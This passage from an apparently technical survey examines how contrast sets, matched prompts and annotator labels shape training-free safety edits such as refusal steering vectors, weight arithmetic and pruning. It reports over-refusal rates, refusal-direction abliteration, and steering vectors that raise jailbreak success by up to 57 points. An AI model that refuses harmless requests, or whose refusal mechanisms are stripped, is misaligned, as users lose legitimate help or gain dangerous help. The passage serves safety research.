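A more thorough kind of matching keeps the request and varies only the reply. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, run each harmful request through the model twice, once followed by the opening of a refusal and once by the opening of a compliant answer. They score how much each output channel of the MLP blocks contributes to the difference and keep the top 15% or 20%. Then they fine-tune two copies of the model on the harmful requests, changing only the selected channels. One copy (θ₊) learns to give the refusals and the other (θ₋) learns to give the compliant openings. The edited model is

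θ′ = θ₀ + α(θ₊ − θ₋)

where θ₀ is the original model and α is the strength of the edit. Because it uses fine-tuning, the method isn't training-free, but its contrast works in the same way. Topic, length and tone of the request are identical on both sides, and anything that both copies learn, such as how to answer this kind of request at all, should largely cancel.

Kasliwal and colleagues also trained models on the refusals alone. Across six models and five kinds of harm, these refused 93% to 100% of harmful requests but also 18.6% to 99.2% of harmless ones. They attribute this to training without compliant replies to balance the refusals and without limits on which weights could change. This explanation can be checked more closely for Gemma-3-4B-IT, because they also report results for a version trained on both kinds of reply without restricting the weights, at up to five strengths. The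 table uses the strength at which this version's refusal rate on harmful requests is closest to that of the refusal-only model. For health, two strengths tie, and the table uses the weaker one.

| Harm | Refusals only: harmful requests refused | Refusals only: harmless requests refused | Both replies: harmful requests refused | Both replies: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 99.8% | 57.0% | 99.2% | 42.0% |
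| Hate | 99.6% | 18.6% | 98.6% | 23.8% |
| Health advice | 99.4% | 83.4% | 99.0% | 89.2% |
| Legal advice | 99.2% | 90.8% | 99.4% | 95.6% |
| Sexual content | 99.6% | 68.6% | 100.0% | 82.0% |

When the edits refused nearly the same share of harmful requests, including the compliant replies reduced over-refusal only for crime. Most of the contrast's apparent benefit therefore comes from lowering the strength. At a strength of 1, the version with both replies refused 83.6% of the crime requests and 2.2% of the harmless ones. Kasliwal and colleagues did not test a similarly weakened refusal-only edit, so their results don't show that the compliant replies prevent over-refusal.

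Even perfectly matched prompts can't separate two traits that the model represents in overlapping directions. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* builds vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness from multiple-choice prompts that are identical except for the answer letter at the end. None of these traits is about refusing harmful requests, yet steering with the vectors raised the success rate of simple attacks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait. In five of the six models, the effect was closely related to the angle between the vector and the refusal direction, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. The smallest model, Qwen 3B, showed no such relation. Removing the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction reduced the effect on attacks.

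### What matching costs

Matching can also remove part of what the edit needs. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (Petrov, 2026) reports that topic-matched harmless requests cancelled most of the difference between the classes in a model with 2 billion weights. The direction that remained was about ten times smaller and had almost no effect on refusal. This result comes from one small model with an unusual architecture, but a weaker signal is harder to estimate from a few hundred examples in any model. If the topic is part of the harm, as it arguably is with instructions for making nerve gas, matching on topic removes useful information along with the confounding.

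Matching also limits coverage, because an engineer can only include a harmful request that has a harmless twin, and some have none. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, make twins by replacing the harmful words in a request with harmless ones. They drop HarmBench's copyright requests and those that come with extra text, because the harm in those requests doesn't come from the prompt alone. ViSU's pairs all start from descriptions of photographs, and ProFS's start from Wikipedia text. A matched set may therefore have less confounding than two unrelated pools but represent a narrower population.

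Matching doesn't guarantee a selective edit either. The edits by Eswar and colleagues that caused so much over-refusal came from matched pairs.

### What the safe examples protect

The clearest evidence that safe examples can protect a model comes from ProFS's centring step, which keeps the direction μ out of the edit. Uppaal and colleagues used 500 pairs to run the edit on GPT-2 with and without this step.

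| Version of GPT-2 | Toxicity | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.0% | 29.7 |
| Edited with centring | 26.8% | 32.5 |
| Edited without centring | 9.9% | 94.9 |

Subtraction alone doesn't cancel μ, the direction for common words and punctuation, because the two sentences of a pair contain different amounts of it (a₊ and a₋ in the factor model). According to Uppaal and colleagues, μ almost coincides with the first singular vector of the uncentred table. Without centring, μ would therefore be one of the two directions that the method removes from GPT-2. Given the words "The quick brown fox", the model edited with centring continued with the lazy dog, while the model edited without it produced "urchin" and an invented Latin name.

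The version without centring has by far the lowest toxicity, so a team that measured only toxicity would choose it. Some of that reduction probably comes from the model producing nonsense, which is rarely offensive. Perplexity also varied much more between random samples of the pairs, with a standard deviation of 14.5 points without centring and 0.3 with it.

Centring protects one direction, the average of the safe sentences, but not abilities that don't show up in that average. The perplexity test can't reveal much about those abilities because its text and the safe sentences both come from Wikitext-2. The results on four larger models are more reassuring. Uppaal and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy over seven tests of reasoning and knowledge, and the edit changed this average by less than one point on every model, for example from 64.2% to 63.6% on Mistral-7B.

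### Where the edited CLIP model lost accuracy

UWM divides by the safe scores to protect ordinary abilities, but CLIP still lost an average of 11.4 points of accuracy across 17 datasets. The losses D'Incà and colleagues report vary widely between datasets.

| Dataset | What the model has to recognise | CLIP | CLIP with UWM | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | Species | 79.3% | 52.3% | 27.0 |
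| Cars | Models | 76.6% | 54.4% | 22.2 |
| Aircraft | Variants | 32.6% | 11.3% | 21.3 |
| EuroSAT | Land use in satellite images | 60.6% | 45.3% | 15.3 |
| Pets | Breeds | 93.4% | 82.2% | 11.2 |
| ImageNet-R | Objects in drawings and other artwork | 85.4% | 79.8% | 5.6 |
| SUN397 | Scenes | 65.2% | 60.5% | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ten broad classes | 95.2% | 91.1% | 4.1 |
| Caltech101 | Everyday objects | 88.7% | 86.6% | 2.1 |

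One hypothesis is that the losses are larger on images less like the safe examples. ViSU's safe pictures show everyday scenes, such as a cat on a pillow or a motorcycle beside a truck, and don't require a model to tell one species of orchid from another. Weights that matter only for such distinctions would have low safe scores, so their ratios would be high if unsafe pictures happened to activate them. The small losses on scenes and everyday objects fit this hypothesis, as does the above-average loss on satellite images.

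Nobody has tested the hypothesis, though, and some of the figures count against it. The drawings in ImageNet-R are unlike ViSU's photographs, but the loss on ImageNet-R is only half the average. The edit also damaged performance on ViSU itself, where the share of safe pictures for which the model found the right caption fell from 39.8% to 32.0%. A simpler explanation is that fine distinctions are fragile, so any damage to the encoder affects flowers and aircraft before it affects cats and trucks. Safe-CLIP and the two gradient-based pruning methods also lost far more on flowers and cars than on Caltech101, but they all used ViSU too, so their results don't show which explanation is right. A direct test would be to add pictures of flowers to the safe examples, repeat the edit and see whether the loss on flowers shrinks by more than the loss on cars.

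### When dividing by the safe score does harm

The safe scores may protect less than their role in the formula suggests. D'Incà and colleagues built UWM up in stages and measured safety and caption retrieval at each one.

| Version | Right caption found for a safe picture | Group safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 39.8% | 1.2% |
| Unsafe score only | 24.3% | 4.6% |
| Unsafe score divided by safe score | 16.2% | 13.0% |
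| The same ratio with adaptive selection | 32.0% | 4.5% |

Dividing by the safe score nearly tripled the group safety score but lowered retrieval performance on safe pictures by 8.1 points, even though this step is meant to spare the weights that safe content needs. One possible reason is that a high ratio only shows that a weight matters more for unsafe content than for safe content. The weight may still matter a great deal for safe content, and UWM reverses its sign anyway.

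Retrieval recovered only with adaptive selection, which chooses the weights to change by their share of the layer's total score, and by then most of the extra safety was gone. (The text accompanying the table gives the final gain in group safety as 4.5 points, but that is the score, and the gain is 3.3.) The finished method is about as safe as the version that ignores the safe scores and retrieves better by 7.7 points. The safe examples may not explain this improvement, because the two versions differ in both the ratio and the selection rule, and the comparison that would separate them, adaptive selection on the unsafe score alone, is missing. The stages may also have changed different numbers of weights, which would affect both columns.

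### Near misses and over-refusal

Near misses are harmless requests that share alarming words or phrasing with harmful ones, like the question about killing a Python process. They can serve both purposes of a safe set. Used as controls, they cancel out the alarming wording, so that what remains reflects the harm itself more closely. They also represent the requests that the edit should protect, because an over-cautious model is most likely to refuse these by mistake.

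The invented two-axis example shows how near misses affect a difference of means. The columns give each kind of request's distance along v̂ as near misses at (0, 3) replace the ordinary harmless requests at (0, 0).

| Request | No near misses | Half near misses | Only near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming wording | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Harmful, everyday wording | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Harmless, alarming wording | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0 |
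| Harmless, everyday wording | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a share *p* of the safe examples are near misses, the wording part of v̂ shrinks to 1 − *p* of its original size. Only a set of nothing but near misses removes it completely, but such a set covers little of recipes, poems or arithmetic, so it would be a poor list of things to keep. An engineer can avoid this conflict by using one set to cancel the wording and another to protect what the model should keep, much as Zhao and colleagues did with their exam questions.

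Probes built without near misses often misclassify them. Wang and colleagues tested theirs on the safe half of XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, and the probes flagged 40% to 80% of them as harmful. An edit computed from the same collections would probably cause over-refusal on such questions, though this is an inference from the probes. Tests with ordinary harmless requests wouldn't reveal this problem. Kasliwal and colleagues, for example, report that their edited models refused only 0.6% to 12.8% of harmless requests, but those requests were general instructions, and the unedited models refused at most 1.4% of them.

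Some recent methods do include near misses. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) uses 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench-Hard as its harmless set to suppress false refusals. These prompts are harmless but look toxic, and leading models refused them. Because the prompts were chosen using existing models' refusals, those models' mistakes may bias the set. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) raised this problem for test sets of slightly altered examples that are built after the models exist. A model that makes different mistakes may over-refuse requests missing from the set.

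MSafeTemp, a dataset built by Neuwinger and colleagues, contains more than 200,000 harmless near misses in 44 languages, made from harmful templates. They report that training on it improved resistance to attacks and reduced over-refusal. This is encouraging, but the training was ordinary fine-tuning on harmful and harmless requests together. Computing the same training-free edit with and without near misses would give better evidence, but that comparison seems to be missing so far.

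Near misses are also hard to label. When Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts to check a sample of their prompts, the experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. They often thought a softened or fictional version still sounded harmful, or could be harmful in a particular situation.

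## Why annotators disagree about what is unsafe

Experts rejected about a third of the "harmless" labels on Neuwinger and colleagues' near misses, but the experts and the researchers who assigned the labels may both have been right, because "harmless" can refer to different things. People who agree on its meaning can still give different labels because they are careless, their instructions are vague or they hold different values. In a training-free edit, the labels determine which average or score each example enters, so a team needs to know what its labels mean before it can say how many are wrong.

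### What the label describes

An "unsafe" label can mean that the request is harmful, that the answer is harmful, or that the model refused. These meanings often conflict.

| What happens | Harmful request? | Harmful answer? | Refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks how to build a bomb, and the model gives instructions | Yes | Yes | No |
| A user asks how to build a bomb, and the model declines | Yes | No | Yes |
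| A user asks how to kill a Python process, and the model declines | No | No | Yes |
| A user asks how to treat a cough, and the model suggests a dangerous dose | No | Yes | No |

Safety edits variously rely on labels for requests, answers and refusals. A team labels requests when it takes its harmful prompts from AdvBench, while Si and colleagues label answers before they prune. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) label refusals in *ALTSTEER*. Their steering method is meant to make a model add an explanation or a safe alternative when it declines a request. They sample 2,500 examples from BeaverTails, a public collection of prompts and chatbot answers, and run the harmful prompts through the unedited model. The refusal vector is the average activation on the prompts that the model refuses minus the average on those it complies with. Because both groups consist of harmful prompts, the subtraction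 should remove most of what makes a request harmful and leave what separates refusal from compliance.

A set labelled by request would put all of these prompts on the same side. On 625 unsafe examples from another part of BeaverTails, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 74.9%, so about a quarter would change sides if a team labelled refusals instead of requests. The split also depends on the model, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 81.4%. With AdvBench, labelling by refusal would hardly work at all. Llama refused 93.5% of its 520 prompts and Qwen 99.2%, which leaves about 34 prompts for Llama's "complied" group and 4 for Qwen's. (Some of the BeaverTails prompts may not be harmful requests in the first place, because that collection labels a prompt together with an answer, and the answer may be the unsafe part.)

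ALTSTEER also uses the refusal vector to decide when to steer. It measures the cosine between the vector and the prompt's activation at every layer, and intervenes if the average is above zero. On Llama, 95.9% of the prompts that triggered steering were harmful, but the method missed 23.5% of the harmful prompts in the test. The choice of label may be partly responsible, because harmful requests that the model answered are on the negative side of the vector. Similar requests are therefore less likely to trigger steering, although they need it most. Kwon and colleagues did not test this explanation. The same label works well for choosing the steering direction, which should go from compliance to refusal.

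Refusals are also easier to recognise than most other properties of an answer. GPT-4o matched the majority of three human annotators on 99.0% of answers when judging whether the answer was a refusal, but on 91.3% when judging whether it offered a constructive alternative. Annotators can see a refusal in the text, but to judge harm they have to guess what somebody might do with the answer.

### More than a hundred opinions on each conversation

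Most annotation projects collect three to five labels for each item, too few to show whether a disagreement is an accident or a real division of opinion. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more. They started with conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. For the main set, 123 raters in the United States each judged the chatbot's last reply in all 350 conversations. The researchers recruited for a balance of ages and ethnic groups, and asked 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. One "yes" was enough to make a rating unsafe. (A second set has 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings each from a pool of 173 raters in India and the United States.)

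Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the ratings from the other 104, just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. Groups differed in how much their members agreed with one another, but the ranking depended on the measure. White raters were the most likely to choose the same answer as the rest of their group and multiracial raters the least likely, but Latine raters agreed most when the measure allowed for chance agreement.

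A safety expert had also labelled each conversation, and five others had checked the label. The expert label differed from the raters' majority label on 34% of conversations. Only the expert considered the reply unsafe in 30% of all conversations, and only the majority did in 4%. A contrast set built from the expert labels would therefore contain many more unsafe examples than one built from the majority labels for the same conversations.

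### Mistakes, vague rules and different values

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement. Operational failures occur when annotators misunderstand the task or carry it out badly. Policy ambiguity means the instructions allow more than one reading. Value pluralism means annotators understand the task the same way but disagree about what is harmful.

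To tell these apart, Oesterling and colleagues infer each annotator's rules from the labels alone. A language model marks which features a conversation contains, such as a false claim or a change of subject. An algorithm then finds combinations of features that predict each annotator's "unsafe" labels. In a trial with two simulated annotators, one who accepted content about weapons and one who accepted content about drugs, the method recovered the difference. Oesterling and colleagues then applied it to the DICES raters and compared each rater's rules with rules learned from the expert labels.

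Some raters called a conversation unsafe whenever the user behaved badly, even if the chatbot replied safely. This was an operational failure, because they had been asked to judge only the reply. They confused two of the meanings in the table above. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled these replies safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them, so Oesterling and colleagues count both cases as ambiguity.

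To study value pluralism, researchers compared rules learned from each demographic group's majority labels. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly, then changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to find this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. When a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, raters with a college education called the reply unsafe, and those with a high-school education or less called it safe. For most groups, the method found rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority did not.

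These examples show that groups can differ, but not how much of the disagreement comes from values. Oesterling and colleagues count ratings from all 123 raters, apparently including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues excluded, so some of the rules may describe careless rating. The boundary between ambiguity and pluralism is also unclear, as they acknowledge, because making a vague rule more precise usually means choosing between values.

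*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) gives a similar but longer list, based on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers. It adds cases where the item contains too little information and cases where the wrong kind of annotator did the work. The table combines the two lists, and some of its examples are invented.

| Source | Example | Suitable response |
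|---|---|---|
| Error, or operational failure | A rater judges the user instead of the reply | Retrain or remove raters |
| Ambiguity | The policy doesn't say whether changing the subject is enough | Rewrite the policy |
| Impossibility | "How many of these can I take?", with no drug named | Add the missing context or drop the item |
| Subjectivity, or value pluralism | Raters differ over tea for a cough | Decide whose view should count |
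| Identity | A model supplies ratings meant to show what people prefer | Change the annotators |

Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, asked 637 people to rate AI-generated images and analysed their 5,372 written comments. Raters often judged the prompt as well as the image, although they were instructed to concentrate on the image. Some treated a badly drawn face as disturbing or as a sign of pain, and others disagreed about whether red paint looked like blood. An engineer who used such labels to edit an image encoder might select weights that respond to poor drawing.

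Wang and colleagues also asked raters how harmful they found each image and how harmful others would find it. On a scale from 0 to 4, men averaged 0.77 for themselves and 1.13 for others, while women averaged 0.98 and 1.21. The difference between men and women persisted after the researchers removed sexual and gender-related images, so it was not simply a reaction to pictures of women. Asking only "Is this harmful?" leaves each rater to choose whose harm to consider. The raters' written comments are less representative than their ratings, since a third of the raters wrote none.

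### What an agreement score measures

Two raters who label at random will still agree some of the time, so researchers usually report a score that corrects for chance. A common one is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the observed disagreement, the share of cases in which two ratings of the same item differ. D_e is the disagreement expected by chance, when the two ratings are drawn at random from the whole pool. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. (For ordered scales, such as 1 to 5, a version of the score counts large differences more heavily.)

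The share of requests that raters call unsafe affects alpha. Suppose two raters label 1,000 requests and disagree on 100 of them. If each calls half of the requests unsafe, the disagreement expected by chance, D_e, is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 and alpha is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.80. If each calls only 10% unsafe, D_e is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 and alpha is about 0.44. The raters agree on 90% of the requests in both cases, but the agreement expected by chance is 50% in the first case and 82% in the second.

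*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) reports an agreement score (alpha) of 0.241 for DICES. If the paper treats "safe", "unsafe" and "unsure" as unordered categories, this would mean that two raters agreed on about 60% of conversations, when chance alone would give slightly under half. Alpha is similar for other subjective tasks, such as rating toxicity (0.272) and offensiveness (0.287), but higher for politeness (0.440).

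If opinion is really divided, an agreement score of 0.24 accurately reflects that division. It would be alarming if every conversation had one correct label that any attentive person could see. Even when individuals disagree, a large group can give a precise estimate of the share of people who consider a conversation unsafe. With 104 raters, the standard error of that share is at most 5 percentage points, compared with up to 29 with three raters. If 40% of people consider a reply unsafe, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will call it unsafe 35% of the time, so its label depends largely on which raters are chosen.

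High agreement doesn't prove that labels are good. Harvey and colleagues point out that annotators can agree because they all misread the instructions in the same way, and that researchers have no settled threshold for a good score. They recommend also asking the same person to label the same item again later. People who contradict themselves are probably guessing or making mistakes, whereas people who consistently disagree with each other probably have different opinions or read the rules differently. They cite a review of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, only 56 of which reported this check.

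Demographic groups seem to explain little of the disagreement in DICES. Xu and colleagues used demographic traits to predict ratings in five datasets and found only a weak signal in DICES. This is compatible with the differences Oesterling and colleagues describe, because groups can differ sharply over a few conversations while most of the variation is between individuals. But the weak signal limits what a team can achieve by balancing its annotators by age or ethnicity.

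### How the labelling screen changes the labels

Even the arrangement of the questions can change the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a labelling task. All five used the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language, and each tweet received three ratings per version.

| Arrangement of the questions | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
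|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The share of examples labeled as hate speech rose from 26.8% in the first version to 33.5% in the fourth. Kern and colleagues suspect that the one-screen layout is the most common in practice because it takes the fewest clicks. In the last two versions, each question received fewer "yes" answers when it came second, perhaps because annotators were tired.

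Kern and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on the labels from each version and tested the classifiers on labels from all five. For offensive language, the classifier trained on the one-screen labels had the lowest balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets), at 77.2% compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. For hate speech, the scores ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%, and the one-screen classifier was in the middle.

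The random assignment makes this strong evidence that the screen affects how often people say "yes", but it is weaker evidence about how the screen affects the labels of individual tweets. The most common hate-speech labels in any two versions had an alpha of only 0.48 to 0.60, but different people had rated each version, and three new raters would have changed some labels even on an identical screen. The experiment concerns trained classifiers, so the effect on a training-free edit is an inference. But an edit also sorts its examples by their labels, so a different screen would change how some of them are sorted.

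### Four ways to handle a disputed label

Suppose eight lenient raters and two strict ones label four requests, but the population that the team wants to represent has equal numbers of each. The team can take a majority vote, drop every request on which the raters disagree, keep the proportion of "unsafe" votes, or weight the votes to match the population.

| Request | "Unsafe" votes: lenient, strict | Majority vote | Drop disputed requests | Keep proportions | Weight to the population |
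|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb instructions | 8 of 8, 2 of 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 100% | 100% |
| How to pick a lock | 4 of 8, 2 of 2 | Unsafe | Dropped | 60% | 75% |
| A sedative dose for a dog | 2 of 8, 2 of 2 | Safe | Dropped | 40% | 62.5% |
| A bread recipe | 0 of 8, 0 of 2 | Safe | Safe | 0% | 0% |

A majority vote treats the request about the lock exactly like the one about the bomb. Keeping the proportions avoids this and is easy to do in a difference of means. If each vote counts as a separate example, six copies of the lock request enter the harmful average and four enter the harmless one. With pᵢ as the share of "unsafe" votes for request i and hᵢ as its activation, the vector is

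v̂ = Σ pᵢhᵢ / Σ pᵢ − Σ (1 − pᵢ)hᵢ / Σ (1 − pᵢ)

Dropping disputed requests removes those near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where the edited model will have the most difficulty, and leaves only obvious cases such as building a bomb or baking bread. This can look cautious because every remaining label has full support, but it creates undercoverage even if the team's original sample was good. Near misses are especially likely to be dropped because they are difficult to label.

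Keeping only the requests that raters label unanimously doesn't reliably remove disputed ones. If opinion in the population is evenly split, three raters will still be unanimous 25% of the time, and the request will stay in the set with a confident label that is effectively random. With many raters, the rule instead drops requests that most people agree on. If one person in ten dissents, three raters will be unanimous 73% of the time, but 104 raters almost never will. Dropping a request is sensible when it lacks the information needed to judge it, but you can't tell from the votes alone whether that is why raters disagreed.

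In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several of these choices. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. Each of the 1,761 answers received about three ratings. They then fine-tuned seven models on different versions of the toxicity ratings. The table gives the average change in toxicity compared with the original models, so a more negative number is better.

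| Ratings used | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| The first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers with full agreement | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. The poor result for full agreement supports this less than it appears to, because raters disagreed about 85.3% of the answers on the five-point scale, which would have left only about 260 answers for training. Comparing the average with the majority is more informative, since both reduce the ratings to one label per answer, and averaging worked much better. But the amount of data may have differed here too, because three raters with five options often produce no majority, and the majority method may have dropped those answers. The experiment also used fine-tuning, and nobody seems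 to have repeated it with a training-free edit.

### Weighting annotators to match a population

The last column of the table of votes uses a method called PAIR, for Population-Aligned Instance Replication, which Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, adapted from survey research. Each annotator in group s receives the weight

w_s = P_s / S_s

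where P_s is the group's share of the population and S_s is its share of the annotators. In the example, lenient raters have a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and strict raters 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which is four times as much. PAIR then copies the labels of the under-represented group until the proportions match. With four copies of each strict vote, the dog question has 2 + 8 = 10 "unsafe" votes out of 16, or 62.5%, and the majority changes from safe to unsafe. Half of the total weight now rests on two people, so if one of them was careless, weighting magnifies the mistake.

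Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR by simulation, using the tweets from the screen experiment. They simulated two types of annotator, one less likely and one more likely than the real raters to call a tweet offensive, with differences of 5 to 30 percentage points. In the balanced set, each tweet had six labels from each type of annotator. They deleted three of the stricter annotators' labels per tweet, then used PAIR to copy the remaining three, and trained a classifier on each version. Their main measure was calibration, the average gap between the classifier's predicted probability and the share of the original raters who had called the tweet offensive.

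For offensive language, the unbalanced labels made calibration worse, especially when the two types differed more, and PAIR restored it to about the level of the balanced set. F1, a measure of how well the classifier makes yes-or-no decisions, hardly changed. For hate speech, which is rarer, PAIR did not improve results over the full set of tweets, but it showed signs of improving them on tweets that the original raters had split on roughly evenly.

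The simulation is favourable to PAIR because annotators differed only by type and the researchers knew each one's type. In practice, a team has to guess which traits matter, record them for its annotators and find matching figures for the population. Weighting reduces bias only if those traits are related to the labels. The demographic signal in DICES is weak, so weighting its raters by age or ethnicity might change little. PAIR also corrects only the mix of annotators, so it can't make up for a kind of harm that is missing from the prompts.

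### Expert rules or public opinion

Before deciding how to weight raters' judgments, a team has to decide whether its safety policy should follow public opinion at all. One argument for using expert rules instead is that danger is often a matter of fact. A chemist knows which household products produce a toxic gas when mixed, but most raters don't, and a majority vote among people who don't know is no safer than a single guess. Written rules also help a company treat similar requests alike. And some public ratings aren't about the reply, as when DICES raters judged the user instead.

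Ali and colleagues argue that small groups of developers have too much influence over what counts as safe, and that expertise should support public participation instead of replacing it. In their data, men rated the same answers 18% less toxic than women did, and models fine-tuned on women's ratings became slightly less toxic than those fine-tuned on men's. Whoever chooses the raters therefore influences the model's behaviour, even without writing a rule. But their claim that inclusive methods also improve safety depends partly on expert judgement, because a language model scored the toxicity and the researchers checked its scores against experts' judgements.

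The 34% disagreement in DICES could mean that the experts recognised dangers the raters missed, or that they applied company rules the public doesn't share. The experts came from the group that writes the rating guidelines, so their agreement with those guidelines isn't independent evidence that the guidelines are right.

Following public opinion can also fail to protect the people most at risk. Under PAIR, a group that makes up 2% of the population gets 2% of the weight, even on a question about abuse directed at that group. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority, so that an objection from any of these groups counts. The added rules can only make a label more unsafe, so a model edited using the combined labels would probably refuse more harmless requests.

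It is probably better for experts to decide whether an answer would work and how much damage it could do, and for the public, especially the people who would be harmed or refused help, to have a say in which risks are acceptable. A locksmith can tell a team whether a set of instructions would open a common front door, but has no special authority on whether a chatbot should give them to someone who claims to be locked out.

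## What wrong and ambiguous labels do to an edit

Some examples will end up in the wrong class no matter who decides what counts as unsafe, because annotators and automatic classifiers both make mistakes. The damage depends on how many examples are mislabeled and which ones. Random errors mostly weaken an edit, but errors concentrated on one kind of harm can leave that harm out of the edit altogether.

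### Random errors in a difference of means

Suppose a contrast set contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and careless annotators flip a share *e* of the labels in each class at random. Let m₊ be the true average activation on harmful requests and m₋ the true average on harmless ones. The requests labelled harmful now average (1 − e)m₊ + e·m₋, and those labelled harmless average (1 − e)m₋ + e·m₊. Subtracting one from the other gives

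v̂ = (1 − 2e)(m₊ − m₋)

When fewer than half the labels are wrong, the vector keeps its direction but gets shorter. With 10% wrong, it has 80% of the length it would have with correct labels, and with 20% wrong it has 60%. It vanishes when half the labels are wrong and points backwards beyond that.

The two classes can have different error rates. *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) describes each noisy class as a mixture of the two true classes in its own proportions. If κ₊ is the share of harmless requests among those labelled harmful, and κ₋ is the share of harmful requests among those labelled harmless, the same subtraction scales the vector by 1 − κ₊ − κ₋. If 30% of the "harmless" requests are really harmful but all the "harmful" labels are right, the vector keeps its direction and 70% of its length, provided the mislabelled requests are a random sample of harmful requests.

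The shorter vector weakens steering by the same factor if the multiplier is fixed, but a team can make up the loss by tuning the multiplier afterwards. Projecting the direction out of the weights doesn't depend on the vector's length. However, sampling error doesn't shrink with the vector, so the direction becomes harder to estimate. If activations vary about equally in both classes, a team needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many examples for the same precision, which is 2.8 times as many at e = 0.2 and 25 times at e = 0.4.

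Many other linear methods tolerate random errors less well. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) proves that random errors change a classifier based on class averages only by the factor 1 − 2e, while common alternatives, such as logistic regression and support vector machines, can do no better than guessing in the worst case. On an artificial dataset designed to mislead the alternatives, with 40% of the training labels wrong, the classifier based on averages made no errors, while a support vector machine misclassified 42% of the test examples. On a standard dataset of iris flowers, the error rates were 13% and 35%. Strong regularisation, which keeps a classifier's weights small, makes most of these methods behave like a difference of means. Probes are often logistic regressions, so selecting neurons with a lightly regularised probe may be more sensitive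 to random errors than computing a steering vector.

### Random errors in a ratio of scores

If a weight's average importance score is 3 on unsafe examples and 1 on safe ones, its true ratio is 3. With 20% of the labels wrong, the unsafe average becomes 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 and the safe average becomes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the ratio falls to about 1.86. In general, a true ratio *r* becomes

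r′ = [(1 − e)r + e] / [(1 − e) + e·r]

As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, r′ increases with r, so the weights stay in the same order. But high ratios shrink much more than low ones, and r′ cannot exceed (1 − e)/e, which is 4 at e = 0.2.

| Share of labels wrong | Length of the difference of means | A true ratio of 3 becomes | A true ratio of 9 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 3.00 | 9.00 |
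| 10% | 80% | 2.33 | 4.56 |
| 20% | 60% | 1.86 | 2.85 |
| 40% | 20% | 1.22 | 1.38 |
| 50% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

UWM selects top weights until their ratios add up to 2% of the layer's total, so compressing the ratios changes its selection. A method that changes a fixed number of top-ranked weights would select the same ones as before. For example, a layer might have 1,000 weights, five with a ratio of 9 and the rest with a ratio of 1. The total is 1,040, and three of the top five weights are enough to reach the required 20.8. With 20% of the labels wrong, the top ratios fall to 2.85 and the total to about 1,009. The top five now add up to only 14.2 of the required 20.2, so UWM also selects six ordinary weights that have nothing to do with unsafe content and reverses their signs. Its selection grows from three weights to eleven.

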